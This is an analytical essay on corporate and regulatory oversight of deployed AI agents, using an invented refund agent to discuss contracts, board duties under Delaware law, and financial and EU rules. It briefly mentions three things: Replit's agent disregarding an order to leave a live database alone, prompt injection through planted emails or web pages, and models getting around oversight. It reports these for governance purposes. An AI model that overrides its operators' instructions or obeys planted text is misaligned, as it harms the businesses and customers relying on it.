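AI model suppliers commonly promise in their standard business terms to defend customers against copyright claims, and make commitments on confidentiality and security. Some offer credits if the service is unavailable. Suppliers rarely promise correct output, and they usually leave the deploying company to judge whether the model suits its purpose. Many also exclude lost profits and cap their total liability, often at the previous 12 months' fees. Suppose $0.4m of the refund agent's annual running cost goes to the model supplier (another invented figure). After a $10m systemic fault, a cap at one year's fees would leave the retailer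 with at least $9.6m of the loss, even if it could prove the supplier was entirely to blame.

A large buyer can negotiate better terms, but Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist promises about how agents will behave, because unwanted autonomous actions are hard to predict. Such a promise might also cost more than the retailer would want to pay. The retailer will probably benefit more from terms that help it prevent losses, such as notice before a model changes, the right to keep the old version while testing the new one, access to logs, and help during an incident. British financial regulation similarly requires firms that outsource important work to obtain disclosure, cooperation and access from their suppliers.

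Even good terms will not give the retailer everything it needs to know. The retailer does not know how the developer trained the model. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not the retailer's refund policy or how the retailer will use the model. Another company may have adapted the model in between. Reed and colleagues note that suppliers keep some information confidential, and that harmful interactions between several companies' components may appear only in live use. A buyer also has to know what to ask for. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a problem of "many hands" and argue that agents widen the existing knowledge gaps between companies. The deploying company therefore bears the risks that nobody else could see, as well as those it created.

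### Agents as employees or insiders

Several people have proposed governing agents much as companies govern staff. Bain compares an agent to an employee with a job description. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar comparison on a podcast in June 2026 and developed it that October in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). Security staff use "insider risk" for the harm that someone with legitimate access can do. Nadella would treat every advanced model as an insider risk because, he argues, any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control.

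Nadella wants companies to set a model's permissions outside the model, keep tamper-proof records of its actions, and never let it be the only check on its own work. He argues that a model provider's assurances do not relieve a company of responsibility. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his call to keep "the supply of intelligence" apart from authority over it, which means that the company using a model should decide what the model may do. Microsoft supplies AI agents and sells software for controlling them, so it benefits if customers accept responsibility and buy the controls. The advice is still sound, and it is consistent with how courts have treated Air Canada and Google.

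The comparison works best for access, because the controls that careful retailers already place on refund clerks carry over to agents. An insider-risk programme also starts from the useful assumption that a trusted insider may do harm without meaning to.

The comparison with an employee works less well for predicting behaviour. An employer learns a lot from a clerk's first six months, and a clerk who was careful in one branch will probably be careful in the next. Anthropic's vending agent, however, did well in one office and badly in another. A model update can also change an agent's decisions overnight. Reed and colleagues add that an agent imitates reasoning about cause and effect and may tolerate risks its user would not, and that both problems are hard to detect. With a clerk, a manager who asks about a strange decision may get a lie, but can usually learn something by asking again or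 talking to colleagues.

Attackers can also redirect an agent with a single paragraph planted in an email or a web page, as Bain explains, whereas to corrupt a refund clerk they have to bribe, threaten or deceive a person who may report it. The refund agent reads text from strangers all day, so any customer complaint could contain an attack. The retailer has to keep the agent's instructions separate from the messages it reads, and assume that this separation will sometimes fail. Looking for the usual signs of a troubled insider, such as debts or a grievance, would not reveal these attacks.

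The legal comparison also has a gap. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, an employer is generally liable for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. This rule applies only if an employee has committed a wrong, and an AI agent cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. An injured outsider without a contract may therefore have to prove that the company itself was careless. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as a company would answer for human writers it hired. If courts or legislatures adopt that view, careful companies will pay for some harms they can now contest.

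Reed and colleagues suggest judging an agent by whether it performs at least as well as a person would in the same situation. This standard is workable for a single refund, since experienced clerks could say what they would have done. It is too lenient for a system that handles a million cases, because the system may repeat an error in every case that week that a company could forgive in one clerk.

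## What must the board itself do?

The hypothetical retailer's directors will never look at individual refunds. The board approves the refund agent, or leaves that to managers, and afterwards knows only what other people report. Company law treats approving the agent differently from overseeing its use. The difference is clearest in Delaware, where roughly two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated, according to Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank.

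### Deciding and watching under Delaware law

The business judgment rule protects a board's decision to invest. A court presumes that the directors acted in good faith, with adequate information, and in the honest belief that the decision served the company's interest. Shareholders who sue have to overturn that presumption, for example by showing that most of the directors had a stake in the supplier. Arguing that the decision was foolish is not enough. If the retailer's directors read the business case, questioned it and approved an agent that later lost $10m, a Delaware judge would not redo the financial analysis behind their decision.

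Once the agent is running, the directors' duty of oversight matters more. Lawyers call claims for breach of this duty Caremark claims, after a 1996 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery. Directors can breach it by failing to set up any system that reports risks to them, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it or act on its warnings. Either way, shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Judge Morgan Zurn (2026) explains in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that even gross negligence is not enough.

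In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court classed this kind of bad faith as disloyalty rather than carelessness. Many Delaware companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but a charter cannot do so for disloyalty. Oversight claims are very hard to win, but directors who lose one may therefore have to pay personally. Shareholders bring the claims on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, so any damages go to the company. They must normally ask the board to sue first, but they can skip that step if too many directors could not consider the request impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves.

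### Blue Bell, Boeing and McDonald's

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after listeria in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people. Food safety is about the most serious risk an ice cream maker has, yet Blue Bell's board had no committee for it and no process for discussing it regularly. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim go ahead on that basis, although nobody had shown that the directors ignored a particular warning. Lawyers now call such risks "mission critical" and expect a board to have its own way of monitoring them instead of waiting for managers to raise them.

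The first Boeing case followed two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. According to Meson's summary, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular reports on it. In September 2021 Zurn allowed part of the shareholders' suit to proceed. She called the first crash a red flag that the board "should have heeded but instead ignored", as Carrier Management (2021) reported. In the settlement that followed, Boeing received $237.5m and agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety, along with new rules on what managers must report to it.

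A 2023 ruling extended the duty to company officers, after McDonald's shareholders accused the company's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. An officer's duty covers only their own area, but officers usually know more about that area than the board does. If the retailer's chief operating officer learned that nobody had sampled the agent's decisions for two months and neither fixed nor reported the problem, that inaction would be harder to defend than the inaction of a director who never heard about it.

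These rulings decided only that the claims could continue, not that anyone was liable, and such cases usually settle. Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta leaders settled an oversight case one day into a trial in July 2025, when no shareholder had ever won on a claim of total lack of oversight (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025)). The settlement was for $190m (Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026)). The Blue Bell trial ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) rated a win for the directors highly probable, although their testimony about the company's reporting had surprised the court. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

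### The second Boeing case

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off a Boeing 737 at about 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to reach defective rivets, not put the bolts back, and made no record of removing them. Shareholders sued the directors again, and on 13 August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case.

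By 2024 Boeing's board had the kind of reporting system it had lacked before the crashes. Directors discussed safety at every board meeting. The new committee of independent directors with relevant expertise met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Managers aimed to tell directors about significant safety incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. The committee met within a day of the blowout, and some members planned to join an inspection of the factory.

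The shareholders obtained the board's papers and filled 95 pages of their complaint with warnings from them, arguing that nearly all were red flags. Zurn replied that this argument risked turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". Many of the warnings concerned ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce. Some did not identify the underlying violation, and others had nothing to do with missing bolts. The papers also helped the directors by showing what managers were doing about each problem. The record showed that managers delayed production increases when quality or supply problems arose, which weakened the shareholders' argument that the board set production targets it knew were unsafe.

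Boeing's workers stamp a manufacturing step to certify that they have completed it. Managers told directors that the level of improper stamping had stayed "steady" from 2021 to 2023, and that efforts to reduce it had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn did not count this as a red flag, because managers were still looking for causes and retraining staff. That is a reasonable way to decide whether directors acted in bad faith. But the aircraft still left the factory without its bolts, and a director who wanted to prevent accidents should have been dissatisfied that improper stamping had not fallen in three years.

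Law firms disagree about how much the ruling changed. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sees a narrower duty, while *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) says that Zurn set out the traditional view. The facts were so much better for the directors than in 2021 that the same law could easily have produced both results. Claims can still survive a motion to dismiss, as they did in a September 2025 ruling against leaders of a drug maker (Jenner & Block, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*, 2026).

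### Business risk and legal risk

Zurn's opinion also limits how far the contrast between investing and watching applies to AI. Delaware courts separate the risk that a company loses money from the risk that it breaks the law. The business judgment rule protects directors' wide discretion over how closely to monitor business risks, but they have no discretion to let the company knowingly break the law. Zurn cites a 2022 decision in which the court observed that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor a business risk.

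The same technical fault in the refund agent could cause either a business loss or a breach of the law. If the agent pays $10m to customers who had no right to refunds, the retailer suffers a business loss, and its directors are probably safe from liability even if they monitored the agent badly. If it refuses valid claims worth $10m, the retailer may be breaking consumer law. Directors who saw a regulator's letters about those refusals and knowingly did nothing would be at much greater risk of liability.

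Delaware law therefore gives a board only a weak reason to monitor many AI systems, and the money the company could lose is a better reason.

British law requires more of directors, at least on paper. The Companies Act 2006 requires them to use reasonable care, skill and diligence, and a company cannot excuse them in advance from liability for negligence. After the trader Nick Leeson bankrupted Barings Bank in 1995, the High Court disqualified three former directors who had failed to supervise the business properly. The judge held that directors may delegate work but must still supervise the people who do it. But shareholders need a court's permission to pursue a derivative claim, so fewer directors face one. Some financial supervisors, including Australia's APRA, also tell boards what they expect on AI.

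### Is AI "mission critical"?

No Delaware court had ruled on an AI oversight claim by 14 May 2026 (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, 2026). A more recent derivative suit, in a federal court in California, accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring signs that Google was unlawfully training AI on creative works, images and voiceprints (Law360, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). The suit alleges violations of law, and oversight claims of that kind are more likely to succeed than claims about lost money. But it mostly concerns how a company built its AI, so even a ruling might reveal little about how closely a board must monitor a deployed AI agent.

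Meson argues that deploying AI is itself "a Caremark event", and that directors' exposure begins before the system is in use. He accepts that the duty depends on what a company does, but thinks it almost certainly reaches the board where AI decides on credit, looks for money laundering, screens job applicants or handles sensitive data at scale. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* goes further, saying that piecemeal oversight at the operating level is not enough and that boards must take a company-wide view of AI risk.

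The argument against treating AI as a whole as mission critical is that the leading cases concerned specific dangers, such as contaminated food and crashing aircraft. "AI" covers both programs that summarise meetings and programs that approve loans, and a board that tried to monitor all of them would do it poorly. Meson's claim about exposure before launch is also hard to reconcile with the requirement of bad faith. Directors who approve an agent without asking how anyone will monitor it may well be careless, but they are not liable for carelessness alone.

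Boards would do better to ask what depends on the system. A bank has a legal duty to look for money laundering, so if an AI system does this work and fails, the failure is in something the board already has to oversee. The retailer's refund agent probably does not need board oversight, because the company could go back to using clerks and survive a bad month. An agent that checked for recalled toys before they went on sale probably would.

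### When AI produces the board's own information

Companies also use AI to find suspicious payments, sort complaints and decide which alerts reach a manager. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, the law professor Pierluigi Matera points out that boards may then depend on AI for the information they use to oversee the company, including its AI. He argues that the legal standard stays the same but the evidence of good faith changes. Directors do not have to understand how a model works, but they do have to know where the company relies on one for monitoring and reconsider from time to time whether that reliance is sensible.

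Directors can consciously ignore signs that a monitoring system has stopped working, though not a warning it never gave. Matera suggests watching for unexplained stability in the number of alerts, and for a gap between what the system reports and what regulators or whistleblowers say. Matera's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, adds that a fall in alerts may be as worrying as a rise.

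Suppose the retailer uses a second AI system to sort complaints, and the board's figures count only the complaints that this system labels as wrongly refused refunds. After an update, the monthly number drops from 300 to 180 (invented figures). If the number of customers disputing payments through their card companies has not dropped, the second system is probably mislabelling complaints, although a director could easily take the lower figure for good news. The simplest protection is to include in every board report some figures that no AI system has filtered, such as card disputes or the results of a sample checked by hand.

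### What boards do now

Few American companies disclose board oversight of AI. *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), by ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, examined the disclosures of 3,048 US companies using data from January 2026. It found that 245 (8%) disclosed board oversight of AI and 275 (9%) had an AI policy. Such disclosure is much more common among the largest companies. Sarah Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* reviewed the 2025 proxy statements that S&P 100 companies sent shareholders before a vote. It found that 54% disclosed board oversight of AI, but only 28% disclosed both oversight and a policy.

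The 8% and the 54% are compatible. If every company that Wenger counted is also among ISS's 245, then about 191 of the other 2,948 companies disclosed oversight, or roughly 6.5%.

Counts of directors who know about AI differ even more. ISS found at least one director with specialised AI skills at 16% of companies. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026), an EY review of the S&P 500, found that 37% of companies cited AI experience for at least one director, up from 11% in 2022. Companies cited it for only 5% of all directors, because a typical board has 11 members and few of them have AI experience. On boards of that size, the two EY figures imply an average of about one and a half such directors at each company that has any. ISS's 16% is lower than EY's 37% mainly because the ISS sample includes thousands of smaller firms.

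The definitions also differ, since ISS counts skills and EY counts experience. Neither tests what directors know. Both could include a director who built machine-learning systems for 20 years and one who only sat on the board of a software company that sold such a system. Some of the rise since 2022 probably comes from companies rewriting the biographies of directors they already had.

In a survey of 772 directors and senior executives in late 2025, 26% said their boards discussed AI at every meeting (Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026)). The share was 63% among organisations reporting a high return on AI and 13% among those reporting a low return. Protiviti, a consultancy, presents this as a reason for boards to discuss AI regularly, but companies whose AI projects are going well also have more projects to discuss. The respondents also rated their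 own returns, and those who feel positive about AI may report both higher returns and more frequent discussion.

Disclosure is a poor measure of oversight. The 8% probably understates how many boards oversee AI at all, since some surely receive reports on it without mentioning them in public. It could still overstate how many do it well, because a company can truthfully disclose that its audit committee oversees AI when the committee hears one presentation a year. Investors would learn more from knowing whether directors had ever refused a request to expand an AI system or ordered managers to fix one.

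### A board report for the refund agent

A useful report on one agent fits on a page. It compares indicators with limits, lists incidents and changes since the last meeting, and gives monitoring spending and the date and result of the last shutdown test. The retailer's board might receive this one in July:

| Refund agent, April to June (all figures invented) | Limit or plan | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
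| Wrong cases in a sample checked by hand | 0.3% | 0.25% (5 of 2,000) |
| Refusals that staff reverse after a complaint | 5% | 8%, up from 4% |
| Loss if every case went wrong until the agent stopped | $5m | $10m, over 24 days |
| Incidents | Tell the committee chair within 24 hours if over $50,000 | One: 41 refunds on old orders, $6,150, found after six days |
| Changes | Test on past cases first | New model version, tested; new policy wording, not tested |
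| Maintenance and monitoring spending | $150,000 | $95,000; one reviewer's post vacant |
| Last shutdown test | Every quarter | 14 February: payments off in 40 minutes, but clerks handled only half the day's cases |

The directors cannot tell whether the agent is within its error limit, even though the reported rate looks satisfactory, because five errors in 2,000 cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1% to nearly 0.6%. They should be more concerned about the refusals, because the share that staff reverse has doubled in a quarter when both the model and the policy wording changed. The refusals also carry the greater legal risk.

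The $10m is an estimate of what could happen, and it is twice what the board said it would accept. At about $411,000 a day, staying within the $5m limit requires a time to stop of about 12 days or less. The directors can pay for faster detection, give the agent fewer cases or raise their limit. They should not keep the $5m limit and merely note the breach again in October.

The $55,000 underspend in the monitoring budget may mean that nobody did the checks, although a project review would treat it as a success. The shutdown test is overdue, and the last one showed that the retailer could turn the agent off but could not yet manage without it. That test was timed from the order to stop, so the 40 minutes do not include the time staff would take to notice a fault.

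The head of customer service, as system owner, can draft the page. The risk function should add its own comment, and internal audit should sometimes trace a figure back to its source. Managers should set a date by which they expect to correct each breach. If they miss it, the matter returns to the board for a decision. This rule would have made it harder for Boeing's stamping problem to stay "steady" for three years.

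Directors should also keep a record of what they asked and what managers did about it. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to keep this record as events happen and to make responsibility for mission-critical risks clear. Frank reports can give shareholders material for a lawsuit, which may worry some managers. Boeing's reports provided 95 pages of it, but the directors won the case because of those same reports. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises boards, calls a documented effort to monitor risk "a bulwark against Caremark liability".

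A company with 200 agents should limit how much it sends its board about them. The board could see a full page only for each agent whose worst plausible fault would cost more than, say, $2m, and a short summary of the rest. The risk function has to add up the potential losses from agents that share a model before applying the threshold, because those agents can fail together.

### Committee or full board?

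Wenger found that among S&P 100 companies that disclosed board oversight of AI, 63% gave it to a committee and 37% to the full board. The committee is most often the audit or technology committee. Henderson and Smith report that only 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, up from 10% in 2018, and that most companies have instead widened the work of an existing committee.

A committee has more time than the full board. Boeing's safety committee could meet three times in the eight days after the blowout, which would be hard for a full board. A committee's members can also learn the subject and recognise a figure that looks wrong. But an audit committee already oversees the accounts and often cybersecurity, so it may have little time for AI. Other directors may also stop asking questions once a committee exists. ISS sees a similar danger in boards that rely on one AI expert. If that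 director resigns or is mistaken, nobody else may know enough to take over or notice the mistake.

The full board is better placed to decide how much loss to accept, because that means weighing the agent against the company's other uses for the money. Lockheed Martin's board keeps primary oversight of AI, while three committees cover its use in finance and auditing, its use in classified programmes, and the training of developers on ethical principles. That probably suits a defence contractor, but a smaller company would risk leaving gaps between the committees.

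At the retailer, the audit committee could review the refund agent's page every quarter and tell the full board about any breached limit. The full board would set the $5m limit once a year and decide whether to expand the agent's powers. The committee chair needs to hear about serious incidents as they happen, and managers need permission to halt the agent without waiting for a board meeting.

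## What do regulators already expect?

The hypothetical retailer's directors can decide how closely to watch the refund agent, but a bank's directors have less freedom because supervisors inspect the bank and tell it what they expect. Some of those expectations are law, and a company that breaks them can be fined. Others are guidance. Ignoring guidance carries no penalty in itself, but a supervisor who sees a bank do so may decide that the bank is badly run and inspect it more closely.

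Regulators' expectations for running AI systems are most developed in finance, where firms already use agents to detect fraud, serve customers and do back-office work. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, called for tighter controls on these agents, warning that their risks can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The Board's recommendations are not binding, so national supervisors set the detailed expectations.

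### What APRA found in Australia

In late 2025 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) examined how a selected group of large banks, insurers and pension funds used AI. It reported the results on 30 April 2026 in a letter to every firm it supervises. The letter names no firms and uses words like "few" and "many" instead of counts, so a reader cannot tell exactly how common each weakness was. The firms examined also had plenty of money for controls, and smaller ones may well be doing worse.

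Many of the firms were trying out or introducing AI to process loan applications, sort insurance claims, stop scams and deal with customers. Their boards took a strong interest in the benefits, but APRA found that many boards still lacked the technical knowledge to question managers about the risks. They relied too much on suppliers' presentations and summaries, and did not examine closely enough how unpredictably a model might behave or how that could affect critical operations. Suppliers write presentations to win sales, so a board is unlikely to find reasons in them to switch a system off.

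APRA also found weak controls over monitoring after launch, changes to AI systems and decommissioning. Firms relied on point-in-time assurance, which means checking a system on a particular date and trusting the result until the next check. APRA considers both this and sample-based assurance ill suited to models that adapt and degrade. Few firms had continuous checks that would promptly show a model's performance drifting. If auditors tested 600 of the invented refund agent's cases on one day each quarter, a systemic fault lasting 24 days would have only a 26% chance of including a test day. If they spread the same 600 checks over the quarter, at six or seven a day, they would see on the fault's first day that every case was wrong. Daily sampling can therefore work well for this kind of fault.

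These firms had not yet adapted their access controls to AI agents. Many also lacked technical barriers against staff using unapproved AI tools, and relied on written policies or on finding misuse afterwards. Jason Lemkin's order to Replit's agent to leave a live database alone also had no technical barrier to enforce it.

Some firms depended heavily on a single AI provider for several uses, and few had tested how they would replace a critical provider. APRA saw little evidence of contracts with specific terms on audit rights, model updates or notice of incidents. These were some of Australia's largest financial firms, with far more bargaining power than a retailer, so the gaps probably exist partly because some firms did not ask for these terms.

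APRA now expects boards to understand AI well enough to set its direction and challenge managers. It wants an AI strategy that fits the firm's risk appetite, with monitoring, reporting and defined triggers for action when a system fails to work as expected. It expects executives to keep an inventory of AI systems, assign an owner for each stage from design to decommissioning, and involve people in high-risk decisions. Where AI supports a critical operation, the firm needs a credible fallback. Monitoring should be continuous and proportionate to how critical the use is. The risk function and internal audit need the skills and tools to assess AI systems for themselves.

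The letter creates no new rules, but APRA's existing prudential standards are binding and apply to AI as they do to other technology. CPS 230, the operational risk standard in force since July 2025, requires firms to keep critical operations going through disruptions and to notify APRA of serious operational incidents within 72 hours. A bank with no fallback for a critical operation would struggle to explain why. APRA warned that firms which fail to control AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity will face stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement.

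### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, and institutions may adapt their approach to their own risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in a technology-rules tracker, confirms that the guidelines cover generative AI and AI agents. The American agencies had chosen to exclude both six months earlier.

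Boards and senior managers have to oversee AI risks with clear accountability. *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026) explains that this includes setting the risk appetite, the framework for managing AI, and the policies and procedures. Institutions also have to identify, assess and manage risks throughout a system's life, so a single approval before launch is not enough.

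A financial institution in Singapore is responsible for the AI in the services it delivers, even when a third party developed, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank that rents an AI agent therefore has the same responsibility to the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) as one that builds its own.

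MAS's expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls, staff and other capabilities by 7 October 2028. A bank could therefore spend a year with directors who answer for its AI but lack some of the controls they need to see how it behaves. This order has a practical case, since someone has to decide how much loss is acceptable before anyone can set an alarm. A bank whose agent already deals with customers would still be unwise to leave its controls until 2028.

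The process is slow compared with the technology. MAS opened its consultation in November 2025, so almost three years will pass between the first draft and full effect. Detailed rules about the models of 2025 would be out of date by then, which is a good argument for guidelines that set out principles. MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong described the guidelines that way to Fintech News Singapore.

Principles leave banks to work out how to apply them, but MAS has given them some help. In March 2026 it published a toolkit written with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms, according to Digital Policy Alert. In July it proposed safeguards specifically for agents, which could mean more safety checks before an agent carries out a task, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026). MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 on what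 further guidance on agents would be useful. Banks cannot use that consultation as a reason to wait, because the October guidelines already cover agents.

MAS guidelines are not law. An institution that departs from them commits no offence and pays no fine, but MAS may take its conduct into account when judging how risky the institution is.

### The gap in American bank guidance

American bank supervisors have expected continuing checks on statistical models since long before AI agents. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. Under this guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7, banks should keep an inventory of their models, have independent experts test them, and review each one at least once a year. The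 Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted the guidance in 2017.

The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with new guidance, which appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30bn of assets. How often and how thoroughly a bank checks a model now depends on the model's importance rather than a fixed schedule. The agencies still describe something close to the operational-risk treatment. A bank compares a model's output with what actually happened, watches for changes in its customers or markets that could make the model perform worse, and considers which models could fail together because they share data or assumptions.

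A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". According to the same footnote, a bank's general risk management and governance should guide its controls on anything the guidance does not cover.

The guidance may cover only part of a process. Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that a disputed card payment is fraudulent, and an AI agent uses the estimate to decide whether to repay the customer, then issues any repayment. The guidance covers the statistical model, because it turns data into a quantitative estimate, but does not cover the agent.

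The OCC announced in April that the agencies would publish a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. These requests ask banks and the public for evidence and often come before new guidance. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned on 9 July, and the agencies do not appear to have published it since.

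According to American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, most commentators took the exclusion as a sign that regulators were stepping back. Other events support that reading. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that federal agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while a group of state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank, warning that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

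An American Banker contributor disagrees with most of the commentary and argues that the agencies left AI agents out because the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that banks' use of generative and agentic AI is still subject to general bank risk management expectations.

The law firm's reading fits the text better, since it almost exactly matches the footnote's wording. The exclusion also changes less than it seems to, because the guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to comply, but they can still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that let an agent pay out millions without checking it could face the same charge of unsafe practice as a bank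 that neglected a credit model.

The commentators who see a retreat are right that the April guidance gives examiners very few written expectations for agents. Examiners find it easier to get a bank to act before a loss when they can point to one. Banks also lose a description of good practice, though they can apply much of it to agents anyway. Comparing outputs with outcomes works as well for an agent as for a credit model, but examining a model's design and assumptions is harder when the bank rents a language model from a supplier that will not reveal how it built the model.

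Supervisors have kept asking about AI anyway. In June, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) cited a Reuters report that they had begun raising it in routine examinations. By October they were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter quoted in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

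The OCC (2026) has also given its examiners a framework for assessing how banks use what it calls "Super Intelligence" in everyday work, including payments, credit decisions and customer service. The framework covers agents, which it sorts into illustrative risk tiers, as well as accountability, human supervision, performance monitoring, suppliers and internal audit. One part extends model risk management to these systems. National banks should therefore expect OCC examiners to ask about their agents, even though the OCC left agents out of its model guidance.

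State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have something similar. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners can use existing tools to make sure AI operates safely, even though the agencies have issued no rules. This seems right for banks that want to use AI safely, but banks that would rather not spend the money may need a rule.

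### The EU AI Act

Outside finance, the European Union's 2024 AI Act sets the most detailed duties for companies that use AI. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market or into service, from deployers, which use them at work. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, mainly those for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement.

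The refund agent is probably not on that list, but an AI system that screened applicants for the retailer's warehouse jobs, or decided which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, probably would be. The Act sorts systems by the harm they could do to people's rights and safety. The $10m systemic fault could therefore make the refund agent the retailer's most expensive AI risk without making it high-risk under the Act.

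Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

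Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a post-market monitoring system under a written plan. They must collect and analyse data on how each AI system performs throughout its life, and some of that data comes from deployers. This helps because deployers see the mistakes, while often only the provider can correct the model. It will work only if deployers look for mistakes and report them to the provider.

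A deployer can also become a provider without noticing. If the retailer's staff used the refund agent to sort job applications, the retailer would probably take on a provider's duties, including those in Article 72, because it had given the agent a high-risk purpose.

These duties are law but do not yet apply. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but amendments that EU negotiators agreed in 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moved to 2 August 2028. Once Article 26 applies, a deployer that breaks it could be fined up to €15m or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

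### State laws on AI developers

AI developers sell models to other companies and run them internally to write code and do research. A developer's own staff may use a new model for weeks before any customer does, often giving it more access than a customer would allow. Three American states now regulate the largest developers, and California's law covers this internal use directly.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, a threshold that only the largest models reach. The main duties apply to those that also have more than $500m in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage,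 in a single incident of a specified kind.

The framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, by default every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1m. SB 53 thus requires the largest developers to treat their running models as a continuing risk, but only for the most extreme losses.

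New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500m in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1m for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). A developer covered by both laws will in practice have to meet New York's shorter deadline, which leaves little time to find out what happened.

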